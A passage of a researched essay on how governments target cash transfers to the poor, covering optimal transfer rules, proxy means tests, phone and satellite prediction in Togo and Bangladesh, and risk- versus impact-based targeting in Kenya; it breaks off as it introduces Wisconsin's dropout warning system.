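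The planner should therefore give only to thatched households until each receives $1. At that point 40 per cent of them are still poor, the same share as among metal-roofed households. The planner should divide any further money so that the two shares stay equal. With an average budget of $1.25 per household, thatched households get $1.50 each, metal-roofed households get $1.00 each, and 20 per cent of each group remain poor.

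Sahoo and colleagues prove the general rule:

t(x) = c − q(x), or zero if that is negative

Here c is the poverty line and q(x) is the consumption level below which a share λ of households with traits x fall. The budget determines λ. In the example, λ is 20 per cent and q(x) is $0.50 for households with thatched roofs and $1.00 for the others, which gives the transfers above.

After the transfers, no group has a poverty rate above λ. Reducing the rate further in one group would mean taking money from another group and pushing its rate above λ. Minimising the average gap therefore also minimises the highest poverty rate in any group that the traits can distinguish.

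The rule is also what Sahoo and colleagues call weakly equitable, meaning that if one group is poorer than another throughout its distribution of consumption, it gets at least as much of any increase in the budget as the other group does. They prove that this holds for the gap and the squared gap, but that in some populations the best policy for minimising the rate violates it. A planner who minimises the rate looks for people just below the line, so a group clustered around $1.90 can take priority over one clustered around $0.50.

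A planner who minimises the poverty gap favours poorer households only because money given to them is less likely to be wasted. The measure gives no extra weight to deep poverty. With perfect information, the tie from the three-household example would return, and the planner would need another reason to put the poorest first.

The guarantee also doesn't cover differences between households with the same traits. These households all receive the same transfer, so the ones left below the line are the poorest in each group. Destitute families whose traits suggest they are better off are at particular risk, because they receive smaller transfers. A household with no consumption of its own ends up at $1.50 if it has a thatched roof but only $1.00 if it has a metal one.

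### The cost of reaching 1 per cent

Sahoo and colleagues applied the method to national household surveys from countries with poverty rates ranging from 1 per cent in Mexico to 84 per cent in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They used between 40 and 420 traits per country. They left out total income because officials would struggle to verify it, and ethnicity, religion and caste for ethical and political reasons. They trained neural networks to learn the rules from 60 per cent of each survey, then tested the rules on the other 40 per cent. They followed procedures they had written down in advance for every country except Malawi, whose data they used to try out methods.

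The goal was to cut the poverty rate from 13 per cent overall to 1 per cent in every country. The table shows yearly costs in 2023 dollars; the figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentages the team report.

| Policy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Transfers based on perfect knowledge of consumption | $52 billion |
| Transfers of varying size that minimise the gap | $211 billion |
| The same objective, but only one transfer size in each country | about $293 billion |
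| Transfers of varying size based only on where people live | about $306 billion |
| The same payment to everyone in a country, just large enough to reach the goal | about $370 billion |
| A universal income of $2.15 a day | about $1,100 billion |

The $211 billion policy costs 19 per cent as much as the universal income. It costs 4.0 times the reduction in the poverty gap that it achieves, because about three quarters of the money goes to people who were not poor or takes poor people past the line. Eliminating extreme poverty would in effect require the universal income, because the last poor households are hard to find. In some of the poorest countries, targeting saves little, since most people there are poor.

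Restricting the policy to one transfer size raises the cost by 39 per cent, which might be worth paying for a rule that people can understand. In Togo the best single transfer was $1.59 a day. Existing programmes pay much less, often around 20 per cent of what poor people already consume, and at that size no budget could reduce poverty very far. An ordinary proxy means test performed about as well as the optimised one-size policy once the team had used the data to choose a better transfer size for it, so in this comparison paying enough mattered more than improving how recipients were chosen.

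The gap was also the better target for a government that cares only about the rate. When transfers could vary, policies trained to minimise the gap reached a given poverty rate at slightly lower cost than policies trained to minimise the rate. This could not happen with perfect optimisation, but minimising the rate requires estimating how many households of each type are at every level of consumption, which takes far more data than estimating the cut-offs needed to minimise the gap. When the team repeated the gap calculation with the smaller set of traits used for the rate, it performed almost as well. A government can therefore report the rate while designing its transfers to minimise the gap.

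Neither measure gives any value to gains above the line, so a more worrying possibility was that minimising poverty would sacrifice people's welfare more broadly. To test this, Sahoo and colleagues trained other policies to maximise the average logarithm of consumption. This standard measure values an extra dollar twice as much for someone with half the consumption, and it counts everybody. With the same budgets, the gap-minimising policies raised it by only 1 per cent less. (Their results section instead describes the level of welfare as 1 per cent lower, which would be a somewhat larger share of the gain.)

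This is good evidence for formalising the goal, because a simple target did almost as well as a fuller one that the team could also measure. The simple target did well partly because the policy cannot identify households just above the poverty line from the available traits, so it gives many of them money too. With much better data, the two objectives could diverge. The policy also cannot take money from anyone, so the worst it can do directly to a household is give it nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, by contrast, concerns machines that can take resources from whatever their objective ignores.

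The choice of poverty line affects the cost more than the restriction to one transfer size does. In 2025 the World Bank adopted a line of $3.00 a day in 2021 dollars, partly because of new price data and partly because the Bank raised the standard of living the line represents. The change added about 125 million people to the 2022 count of the extremely poor. Reducing the poverty rate to 1 per cent under the new line would cost $347 billion a year, 64 per cent more than under the old one. The economist Lant Pritchett argues that "dollar a day" poverty should be a milestone for development and not its end goal.

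Even with a fixed poverty line, the number of people counted as poor depends on how a survey measures consumption. India, one of the 34 countries, has redesigned its surveys. According to the Center for Global Development's *India Has Reduced Poverty. The Question Is*, the redesign makes it hard to be certain of the World Bank's claim that extreme poverty there fell by 90 per cent.

### What the formulation leaves out

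The objective describes a single moment, but households often move back and forth across the poverty line, sometimes from month to month. Most of the surveys are several years old, and a rule learned in one year would become less accurate in later ones. The $211 billion is also a yearly cost, so the formulation does not distinguish between a payment that a family will need again next year and one that ends the family's need for help.

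The formula assumes that a household spends the whole transfer, and adds it to what the household already consumed. Sahoo and colleagues argue that this assumption is cautious, because a family that invests some of the money presumably expects to be at least as well off as if it had spent it all. They also cite reviews that found that transfers tend to increase work and earnings. Their objective does not take into account which households would gain most from a payment.

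Households might also change their traits to qualify. Choosing verifiable traits reduces this risk, and a nationwide experiment in Indonesia found little evidence that eligibility rules distorted what people bought. But payments as large as $1.59 a day would give people a stronger motive to do this than the smaller sums most programmes now offer.

Large transfers also affect the surrounding economy. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) describes a programme in Malawi through which the charity GiveDirectly is paying up to 230,000 adults about $700 each, roughly a year of the country's economic output per person. The economist Dennis Egger, who has studied the charity's programmes, finds that each dollar generates about $2.50 of local economic activity over 30 months, with only marginal price increases.

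If that held everywhere, the cost estimate would be too high. But Sahoo and colleagues warn against dividing the estimate by 2.5, because the poorest households may not get a proportional share of the extra income. Their policy would also cost an average of 16 per cent of GDP in the countries studied, while foreign aid to those countries averages 7 per cent. Inflows on that scale could push up exchange rates, an effect that village experiments are too small to detect.

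Poverty in this formulation means only low consumption. The analysis divides a household's consumption equally among its members, so it misses poor people in households that are comfortable overall. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may differ from what local communities mean by poverty. The surveys also under-represent refugees and displaced people. Paying all of them $2.15 a day would add at most 0.04 per cent of world GDP to the global cost, so this omission is easier to correct.

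The formula takes the budget as given, but raising the money is a political problem. Sahoo and colleagues extrapolate that reducing the global poverty rate to 1 per cent would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of world GDP. Rich countries' aid amounted to 0.21 per cent of world GDP in 2023, and they have since cut it sharply. In a 2026 survey, 73.5 per cent of respondents in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5 per cent of their country's GDP to the governments of poor countries. This is weak evidence that voters would accept the cost, because respondents did not have to pay anything.

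The formulation is already influencing policy proposals. In *End of extreme poverty*, Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026) ask wealthy donors for about $1 billion a year, preferably for five years, to test cash transfers across a whole country. Faye runs GiveDirectly, and Blumenstock belongs to the group. Their memo uses figures from the December 2025 version of the study, which covered 23 countries and put the cost at $170 billion. The group presents poverty as a financing problem that donors can tackle "without having to delve into the complexities of institutional reform".

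Avoiding those complexities is an advantage for a family that needs food this year. But the memo calls the plan a "no-lose proposal" because millions of people would receive cash even if few of them escaped poverty permanently. That is plausible when the alternative is doing nothing. If the money would otherwise have paid for clinics, the plan could leave people worse off, and an objective based on consumption might not capture that harm. Kharas and colleagues acknowledge that cash transfers do not build roads, staff clinics or train teachers. Sahoo and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that the money is new, not diverted from programmes that already improve living standards.

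## Predicting poverty from phones and satellites in Togo and Bangladesh

The cash policies in the 34-country study set payments according to household traits, so a government would need a record of those traits for every household to adopt one. Many poor countries have no such record, or only one that is years out of date. Researchers have tried using mobile phone records and satellite images instead, because companies and space agencies already collect them.

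### How a proxy means test works

A proxy means test measures consumption for a few households and estimates it for the rest. *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data* (Aiken, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Interviewers spend two or three hours with each household in a small representative sample, recording what it consumes. They also note traits that are quick to check, such as the number of rooms, the roof material and whether anyone owns a motorcycle. An analyst then fits a formula, traditionally a linear regression, that predicts consumption from these traits. Interviewers then collect only these traits from every household that might qualify. The formula turns the traits into a score, and the programme enrols households that score below a cut-off.

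Suppose a formula starts at $2.00 a day per person, adds 60 cents for a metal roof and 50 cents for a motorcycle, and subtracts 15 cents for each child. A family with a metal roof, four children and no motorcycle scores $2.00, so it qualifies if the cut-off is $2.15. The family next door has the same kind of roof and the same number of children but owns a motorcycle, so it scores $2.50 and does not qualify, even though it may be much poorer than the first family if its main earner died last month.

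Turning that family away would be an exclusion error, which means failing to select someone the programme was meant to reach. An inclusion error is selecting someone it was not meant to reach. Researchers often compare methods by giving each one as many places as there are poor households. Each poor household that a method misses then leaves a place for one that isn't poor, so the two error rates are equal and the share of poor households found is enough to describe both. According to Aiken, error rates of 35 to 55 per cent are typical when a programme targets the poorest fifth of a country.

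These rates are calculated as if measured consumption were the true measure of poverty. The main alternative to a proxy means test is to let residents decide who in their community is poorest, and they may define poverty differently. J-PAL's *The challenges of targeting social protection programs* (2022) describes an Indonesian experiment that compared the two methods. The proxy means test was better at reaching the people who were poorest according to the survey data, but participants were more satisfied with community selection, and communities had their own understanding of poverty. A village that ranks an isolated widow as poorer than a family with lower consumption is wrong only if poverty is defined as the survey defines it.

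The household visits are expensive. In the programmes for which Aiken found figures, a proxy means test cost a median of $4.00 per household screened. Governments generally plan to repeat the visits every two or three years but typically take five to eight.

### Phone records in Rwanda

Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, tried to do without the visits. They telephoned 856 subscribers of Rwanda's largest mobile network and asked about their housing and possessions. With the subscribers' consent, they linked the answers to records of each person's calls and texts.

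The target variable was an index of assets, which the team built with a standard technique that weights survey answers so that their sum captures as much of the variation between respondents as possible. A program then generated several thousand statistics from the phone records, such as the timing of calls, the structure of each person's network of contacts and how much they moved around. A second procedure discarded those that did not help predict the index. The final predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the index, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

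The team next predicted the wealth of 1.5 million other subscribers and averaged the results by district. Across Rwanda's 30 districts, these averages correlated at 0.916 with a wealth index from a government survey of 12,792 households. The phone survey had cost $12,000 and taken four weeks, whereas a typical national household survey costs more than $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months.

The district result is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would choose households, because averaging thousands of predictions cancels many individual errors. Blumenstock and colleagues also point out that part of the correlation comes from the large difference between urban and rural areas. For individuals, the correlation is 0.68, so the predictions account for a little under half of the variation in the index. A government could use such a model to find the poorest districts and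 still choose the wrong families within them.

### Why call an asset index "poverty"?

Blumenstock and colleagues wrote that they were predicting "poverty and wealth", although their target was an index of possessions and housing. Jacobs and Wallach would attribute this to computer scientists' habit of confusing a concept with the way it is measured. Mussgnug argues in *AI Operationalism* that carelessness is only part of the explanation, because the word "poverty" also makes the output look relevant to policy.

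A prediction of poverty seems plainly useful to governments that want to reduce it, but a prediction of an asset index needs a justification. Much of this research uses the wealth index from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a series of household surveys in developing countries, or an approximation of it. Development agencies use that index comparatively little. Its weights come from a statistical procedure rather than a view about which possessions matter, and its scores are not comparable between countries or over time. The index also changes slowly, since a family that loses its income in March may still own its television in April. Yet researchers promote phone and satellite methods largely as a way to get frequent updates. Mussgnug thinks the index is popular with researchers because it is freely available and easier to predict from phone records and images than consumption is.

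Mussgnug supports this explanation by observing that researchers seem to equate a measure with poverty most often when they use this convenient index, and less often when they predict an established poverty measure. Mussgnug adds that avoiding the confusion would take no special expertise, since a researcher who knew nothing about debates over poverty could write "wealth index" and leave open how it relates to poverty. Mussgnug does not claim that anyone planned the substitution.

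The name "AI operationalism" refers to an idea of the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept means only the operations used to measure it. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already applied similar reasoning to intelligence, which he defined as what the tests test. Anyone who accepts Boring's definition cannot ask whether the tests measure intelligence badly. Mussgnug doubts that poverty researchers believe anything so extreme. They fix the meaning of "poverty" for practical purposes, but the effect on debate is similar. Critics can't argue that the measure differs from poverty itself, and the work is judged only by its predictive accuracy.

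Mussgnug sees some value in fixing a meaning this way if researchers do it explicitly, provisionally and for a limited purpose. It can give them something to study while a concept is still taking shape, although this applies less to an old concept such as poverty. Mussgnug also credits several teams with distinguishing the concept from its measure, among them Marcinko and colleagues (2022), McBride and colleagues (2022), Spandagos and colleagues (2023), and Al Kez and colleagues (2024), who predicted energy poverty in the United Kingdom.

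The claim about why researchers use the word is hard to test, and Mussgnug relies on examples without counting how often the pattern occurs. The criticism of the Rwanda paper is also slightly harsh, because the paper labels its results "composite wealth index" in several places and defines the poor as people near the bottom of that index.

Aiken tested whether phone records could be used to measure the effects of cash payments in Togo on outcomes including food security, mental health and asset wealth. The records helped predict asset wealth but none of the other outcomes, so the predictions did not show the programme's effects. A government that treated them as a measure of poverty might have concluded that the payments had achieved nothing.

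### Emergency payments in Togo

Togo used predictions of this kind to decide who received money. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people about $20 a month through their phones during the COVID-19 lockdowns. The government had no register of household living standards, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. But a recent voter register listed occupations, so the government began with informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé.

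Later that year the government worked with GiveDirectly to extend the programme to the rural poor. It wanted to prioritise the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, and then the poorest people living there. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues developed a two-step method for this, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

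The team used satellite images to choose the cantons. It took existing wealth estimates for every square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres and averaged them by canton, giving more weight to squares with more people. Few surveyed villages are available for training models of this type. Mussgnug describes a common solution in which a neural network is first trained on a task with far more examples, such as predicting from a daytime image how bright a place is at night. A second model then predicts the survey results from the visual features the network has learned. Such models are better at distinguishing rich places from poor ones than at detecting changes in wealth. Aiken reports that an early model explained 40 to 55 per cent of the variation in wealth between villages in four African countries, while a later one explained only 15 to 17 per cent of year-to-year changes in asset wealth.

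Phone records determined which individuals qualified. In September 2020 interviewers telephoned thousands of subscribers in the eligible areas and obtained 8,915 usable responses. They could not measure consumption in a 40-minute call, so the team calculated a proxy means test score for each person and trained a model to predict it from records held by Togo's two mobile operators. People registered in the 100 cantons qualified if the model estimated their consumption at less than $1.25 a day.

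The budget covered 29 per cent of people in the eligible areas, so Aiken and colleagues compared the methods by the share of the poorest 29 per cent each would find. The phone model found 47 per cent of them. Choosing people by prefecture would have found 39 per cent, and choosing by canton, a smaller unit, would have found 33 per cent. A lottery would have found about 30 per cent, and the original rule based on informal occupations only 22 per cent.

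The phone model was clearly better than the other methods available, but these figures measure its agreement with another estimate, a proxy means test that captures only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. Aiken and colleagues therefore also simulated a nationwide programme, using an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019 that had measured consumption directly. There the phone model identified 50 per cent of the poorest people, only slightly more than the 48 per cent identified by targeting the poorest cantons, and less than the 52 per cent identified by a simple rule that favoured agricultural workers. The phone model had a larger advantage in the rural programme because people there lived in more similar places, so location was less useful for identifying the poor.

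### A direct comparison in Bangladesh

In the Cox's Bazar district of Bangladesh, researchers compared phone records with household visits. Aiken describes a census of about 106,000 households, from which the team drew 5,006 for a detailed consumption survey. They obtained phone records from all four mobile operators and calculated about 1,500 statistics for each subscriber. Their proxy means test used 45 household traits. They also held meetings in 180 neighbourhoods, where residents ranked local households from poorest to richest.

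GiveDirectly had money for about 21 per cent of the households. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) reports results from a 2025 working paper by Aiken and four co-authors. Phone records identified 32 per cent of the poorest households, compared with 52 per cent for the proxy means test.

| Target group | What counted as the truth | Lottery | Phone model | Proxy means test |
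|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 29% in rural Togo | Proxy means test score | 30% | 47% | Not tested |
| Poorest 29% in Togo as a whole | Measured consumption | 29% | 50% | 63% |
| Poorest 21% in Cox's Bazar | Measured consumption | 21% | 32% | 52% |

The 63 per cent for Togo is probably optimistic, because the formula was perfectly calibrated to the population the team tested it on. Even so, the phone method in Cox's Bazar was only 11 percentage points better than a lottery, while the proxy means test was 31 points better.

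The community meetings did slightly worse than the phone records. Given a random pair of one poor and one better-off household, the phone model ranks them correctly 61 per cent of the time, the meetings 58 per cent, the proxy means test 82 per cent and a coin toss 50 per cent. Asking households separately to rate their neighbours gave 66 per cent, so residents seem to have known more than the meetings revealed.

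Phone records are cheaper to use because screening one more household costs almost nothing once the model exists. Pritadrajati notes that they could be more cost-effective in large populations. By a rough calculation, a proxy means test that costs $4.00 for each household screened and selects 21 per cent of them costs about $19 for each household paid. If a programme used phone records instead and added that $19 to each payment, only 32 per cent of its payments would go to the poorest households, compared with 52 per cent under the proxy means test. On these figures, the programme would deliver more money to the poorest households only if the original payment was below about $30. This threshold rises when a programme has to screen more households for each one it pays.

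### People who leave no data

The 47 per cent result in Togo comes from a survey of mobile subscribers, so it does not count people without phones as missed. In the 2018–2019 survey, about 15 per cent of people lived in a household with no phone. In rural areas the figure was 23 per cent, and 33 per cent of women had their own phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. People could register with a borrowed phone, but they still needed a SIM card, and the model could score only cards with recent activity.

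Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men or produce significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups. These results are reassuring about people in the phone data, but they don't establish whether women and men were equally likely to be in it.

The programme missed many other people because they never signed up. About 40 per cent of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to sign up, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. If poor voters signed up at the same rates as everyone else, and the model correctly identified 47 per cent of those who did, then the programme reached about 14 per cent of poor voters in those areas. A perfect model would have raised this only to 29 per cent.

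Average accuracy can therefore improve while the same people remain excluded. Imagine 100 poor households, 15 of which have no phone. An old model identifies 40 of the other 85, and a new one identifies 60. The share of poor households identified rises from 40 to 60 per cent, but the 15 without phones still get nothing. If the evaluation covers only households with phones, the result looks even better, rising from 47 to 71 per cent.

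Pritadrajati makes a similar point about people whose work leaves few records, such as those who sell food from home, help at harvest time or work unpaid in a family business. The households that are hardest to observe may also be more likely to be poor. If selection is repeated, a model that uses the same kind of data will tend to miss the same people again, whereas a new lottery gives everyone another chance.

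Someone also has to decide what happens to households with no score. In the Bangladesh comparison, the phone method could not rank 6 per cent of households, and the researchers placed them last. In an earlier study of very poor villages in Afghanistan, Aiken and colleagues tried selecting households without phones first, then ranking the others by their phone records. This worked well because lacking a phone was a good sign of extreme poverty there. It would work less well where phone ownership is only weakly related to wealth, or where people could gain by hiding their phones.

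### Errors in the survey behind the model

Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, measured how much harm a model can do by learning the errors in its survey data. They used an experiment in Tanzania that had randomly assigned different consumption questionnaires to about 4,000 households. Some households reported from memory, while others kept diaries, which are generally more accurate. Dietrich and colleagues trained one proxy means test on each kind of data and applied both to 300 households that had kept diaries.

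The formula trained on diaries labelled 39 per cent of these households as poor, which matched the share in the diaries. The formula trained on memories labelled 53 per cent as poor. Despite this difference, their overall accuracy was similar, at 72 per cent for the diary formula and 70 per cent for the memory formula. The memory formula missed fewer poor households but selected many more that were not poor, so a fixed budget produced smaller payments.

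Dietrich and colleagues then calculated the loss of social welfare compared with perfect targeting, giving more weight to money that reached poorer people. The loss was up to 5 percentage points greater with the memory formula. Smaller households bore most of the extra loss. In a large household, the person answering may not know what everyone else has consumed, so the household appears poorer than it is. The formula then gives household size too much weight as a sign of poverty and ranks small households as less poor than large ones with the same consumption.

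The season of the survey matters too. In Malawi, 61 per cent of households surveyed in the harvest season were poor, compared with 69 per cent in the lean season. Formulas trained on each season's data gave different results for 16 per cent of smaller households but only 5 per cent of larger ones.

In the Malawi data, a machine-learning model classified 81 per cent of households correctly and a linear regression 80 per cent, yet the machine-learning model caused the larger welfare loss. When the budget is fixed, the number of households a model labels as poor determines how much each of them receives, and accuracy does not measure this effect. When Dietrich and colleagues instead fixed the payment per household and let the total cost vary, the machine-learning model did better.

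In Togo, survey answers about consumption shaped the proxy means test, and the phone model was then trained to predict the test's scores. Any bias in the answers could carry over into the test and then into the phone model, and the model's measured accuracy would not reveal it. J-PAL notes that phone and satellite methods still depend on household surveys for this kind of "ground truth", so they reduce the need for surveys but don't remove it.

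### When the alternative is a worse rule

These errors have to be compared with those of the options a government actually has. Aiken and colleagues present phone data as a supplement for crises and for places where other data are missing or out of date, and do not recommend replacing household surveys with them. Togo could not have built a household register during the pandemic. The researchers had to postpone an in-person survey planned for early 2021 when infections rose again. The government's realistic alternatives were to select people by location or occupation, hold a lottery, pay everyone a very small sum or pay no one.

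The phone model did better than the location and occupation rules in the rural programme. People without phones would have received nothing under those rules either, because Novissi paid through mobile money. Aiken and colleagues also considered dividing the $4 million budget equally among all 154,238 registrants, or about $26 each. By their measure of social welfare, every targeting method they compared could improve on this if the programme chose a suitable number of recipients.

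This defence is persuasive for Togo in 2020, but it weakens with time. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which removed most of the advantage over geographic targeting. A government that keeps using such a model has to pay for new surveys, and once interviewers can travel again, it could also start building a household register.

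A crisis may also change who needs help most. The model was designed to find the poorest people, as the government had asked, but a lockdown or a flood can impoverish previously comfortable families. Aiken and colleagues suggest that a model could instead be trained to identify people whose consumption has fallen sharply. That may be difficult, because phone records in Togo later turned out to predict little besides asset wealth.

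The defence is weaker in Cox's Bazar, where interviewers had already visited every household in the study villages. Simpler survey-based methods, including a short poverty scorecard, ranked 72 to 74 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 61 per cent for phone records. GiveDirectly's programme still used phone records to choose its recipients. J-PAL suggests that programmes let people appeal against such decisions, though it warns that this may be cumbersome. A family without a phone would need a way to appeal in person.

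## Who is worst off and who would be helped: cash in Kenya and school dropout in Wisconsin

The comparisons in Togo and Bangladesh scored each method by how many of the poorest people it found, which does not show how much a payment would help them. "Targeting those in need" can mean choosing the people who will be worst off without help or those who will benefit most from it, and these may be different people.

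### Two different predictions

Let Y(0) be the outcome a person would have without a programme, Y(1) the outcome with it, and X the traits an agency can observe. Suppose that higher outcomes are better. An agency looking for the worst-off people estimates

b(x) = E[Y(0) | X = x]

and helps those with the lowest values, where E is the average among people with traits x. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, call this risk-based targeting. An agency looking for the largest improvement estimates

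τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

and helps those with the highest values. This is the average treatment effect for people with those traits, meaning the difference the programme makes to their outcomes.

Suppose a school can tutor two of four students. The names and numbers are invented.

| Student | Chance of graduating without tutoring | Chance with tutoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
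| Ben | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Carla | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Dev | 95% | 96% | 1 point |

Ranking by risk selects Ana and Ben and adds 0.22 graduates on average, while ranking by treatment effect selects Ben and Carla and adds 0.35. Ana may be working nights to support her family, in which case an hour of algebra won't change much. A grant that let her stop working might help her more than it would help anyone else on the list. Treatment effects depend on the kind of help offered, so a different kind could reverse the ranking.

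The school might still choose Ana over Carla on the grounds that a gain matters more to someone with worse prospects. That choice would be justified only if each point added to Ana's chances counted at least seven and a half times as much as a point added to Carla's.

Risk is much easier to estimate than the effect of help. Records from before a programme began show how people fared without it, so a model can learn b(x) from them. No record can show both what happened to Ana with tutoring and what would have happened without it. Estimating τ(x) therefore requires comparing similar people who did and did not receive help, preferably in a trial that assigned the help at random.

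### Cash grants in Kenya

A trial in Siaya County, in western Kenya, was large enough to compare the two rankings. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly offered grants to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Each household received about $1,000 in three instalments over eight months, roughly three quarters of what an average household there spent in a year. Interviewers surveyed households before the grants and again 9 to 31 months after the payments were scheduled to start.

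*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4,749 eligible households from villages with and without grants. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and sat on its board. The team predicted each household's consumption per person without a grant, and the effect a grant would have on its total consumption. They based both predictions on 16 traits of the sort found in a proxy means test, including household size, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before.

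The team made both predictions with random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. Each tree splits households into groups by their traits. Trees that predict effects use the splits that make the gap in outcomes between households with and without grants differ most across groups. The team divided the sample into five parts and predicted the results for each part with a model trained on the other four, so no household's own outcome influenced its prediction. They repeated this 150 times with different divisions.

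They then labelled the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption per person "most deprived", and the half with the largest predicted effects "most impacted". They did the same for assets and income. The table gives measured averages for each half, in 2016 dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

| Outcome | Per person without a grant: most deprived | Per person without a grant: most impacted | Effect per household: most deprived | Effect per household: most impacted |
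|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | $503 | $911 | $247 | $405 |
| Assets | $53 | $336 | $154 | $188 |
| Income | $170 | $323 | $79 | $94 |

If deprivation and impact were unrelated, about half of the most deprived households would also be among the most impacted. The share was 26 per cent for consumption and 45 per cent for income, so the conflict between reaching the most deprived and reaching the most impacted depends heavily on the outcome an agency chooses.

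A test rejected the hypothesis that grants affected everyone's consumption equally, but did not reject it for assets or income. Even for consumption, the team's preferred 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in effects runs from $31 in favour of the deprived half to $268 in favour of the impacted half. Cash probably does more for some households than for others, but the trial leaves some doubt about whether the poorest gain less.

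Household size was the most important predictor of both deprivation and impact. The most deprived households had three members on average and the most impacted had six, but every household received the same grant. The average gain was $247 per household in the deprived half and $405 in the impacted half. Dividing these gains by average household size gives roughly $83 per person in the deprived half and $67 in the impacted half. Haushofer and colleagues use household totals because each grant cost the same, which is reasonable, since a grant to the impacted half produced more total benefit. A programme that paid per person would face a different trade-off.

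The results for food also depend on the measure. An index based on questions such as how often people skipped meals improved about equally in both halves. Total spending on food, including home-grown food, rose by $131 in the most impacted half and $73 in the most deprived, although the uncertainty was again wide. Haushofer and colleagues prefer the total because the index behaves like a measure per person, so it makes effects in large households look small. An agency that cares mainly about hunger could reasonably give the index more weight.

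### How much priority for the poorest?

The larger effects in one half do not settle who should receive the grants, since a dollar may be worth more to a poorer household. Haushofer and colleagues represent this judgement with a function that values consumption of y dollars per person at

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

An extra dollar is then worth e^(−αy). If α is zero, a dollar counts equally for everybody. As α rises, the value of a dollar falls more steeply with consumption. For each α, the team selected the half of households where grants would add the most value. The second column is calculated from the consumption averages above. The last two columns give the results from the published version of *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025).

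| α | Value of a dollar at $503, relative to one at $911 | Share of the most deprived selected | Share of the most impacted selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | about 450 | 96% | 29% |

An experiment in Nairobi that measured people's attitudes to risk gave an α of about 0.001. A planner with that value would choose a mixture of the most deprived and the most impacted, with somewhat more of the most impacted. To select nearly all of the most deprived, the planner would have to value a dollar at least 20 times as much for a typical household in the deprived half as for one in the other half. Haushofer and colleagues therefore conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive". The conflict had looked much worse in the 2022 version, where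 only 36 per cent of the most deprived were selected at the highest α.

The conclusion applies to a planner who can combine both predictions. An agency that could only choose one half or the other would face a closer decision. The average effect on consumption was 1.64 times as large in the impacted half, so by a rough calculation the deprived half becomes the better choice if a dollar there is worth more than 1.64 times as much as in the impacted half. Under the logarithmic measure used in the 34-country study, it would be worth about 1.8 times as much. A simple rule that favours the poorest would then be defensible, although a planner with good estimates of both deprivation and impact could do better.

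A poor estimate of the treatment effect can badly mislead an agency. When the team used ordinary linear regression to choose a group with α at 0.001, the regression predicted an average gain of $815 per household. The measured gain was $346, less than the roughly $440 in the group the forest chose. An agency relying on the regression would have believed it had found households that were both very poor and exceptionally responsive.

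Ranking by effect also selects fewer widows than ranking by deprivation, which the objective does not take into account. Widows made up 36 per cent of the survey respondents in the most deprived half, compared with 12 per cent in the most impacted half. If widows gain less because they have fewer working adults at home or fewer chances to trade, selecting the most responsive households would reinforce that disadvantage. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that such households may need other forms of help, or support over a longer period. Their formula includes neither option, because it covers only the choice of who receives a one-off grant.

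### Inferring what a programme valued

The Kenyan analysis starts from a value judgement and calculates who should receive money. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, instead start from a programme's past decisions and ask what values would make those decisions consistent.

A household might come first because its gain counts for more, because it gains more from the programme, or because it gains in something the programme especially values, such as schooling or health. In simplified form:

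priority = weight on the household × sum of (weight on each outcome × effect on that outcome)

Machine learning estimates the effects. The method then finds the weights that best fit the order in which the programme selected people.

Suppose a programme gives two households the same priority, although a payment would improve the first household's outcomes by 30 units and the second's by 20. If the programme valued a unit of benefit equally for both, it would rank the first household higher. It ranks them the same, so it must give a unit of benefit to the first household only two thirds of the weight it gives a unit to the second.

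Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that gave priority to indigenous households. These households also benefited more from the programme than others did, by a larger margin than their priority reflected. The programme's choices were therefore consistent with placing less weight on indigenous households than on others. Weighting everyone's gains equally would have given indigenous households even higher priority.

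Officials did not necessarily care less about indigenous families. They may not have known who would benefit most, and an official who expected equal gains could have believed that the rule favoured indigenous families. The inferred weights also depend on which effects the researchers measure and how well they estimate them. The method is most useful as an audit, because a ministry can look at the implied weights, which nobody chose deliberately, and change the rule if it would not defend them in public.

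### Predicting dropout in Wisconsin

Schools face the same choice between helping the students most at risk and helping those who would benefit most, usually with much less evidence about who would benefit. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, introduced in 2012, estimates how likely students in sixth to ninth grade are to finish high school on time. The model is trained on earlier students' records, including test scores, disciplinary history, race and family income. Schools receive a list that labels each student as low, moderate or high risk, and decide how to respond.

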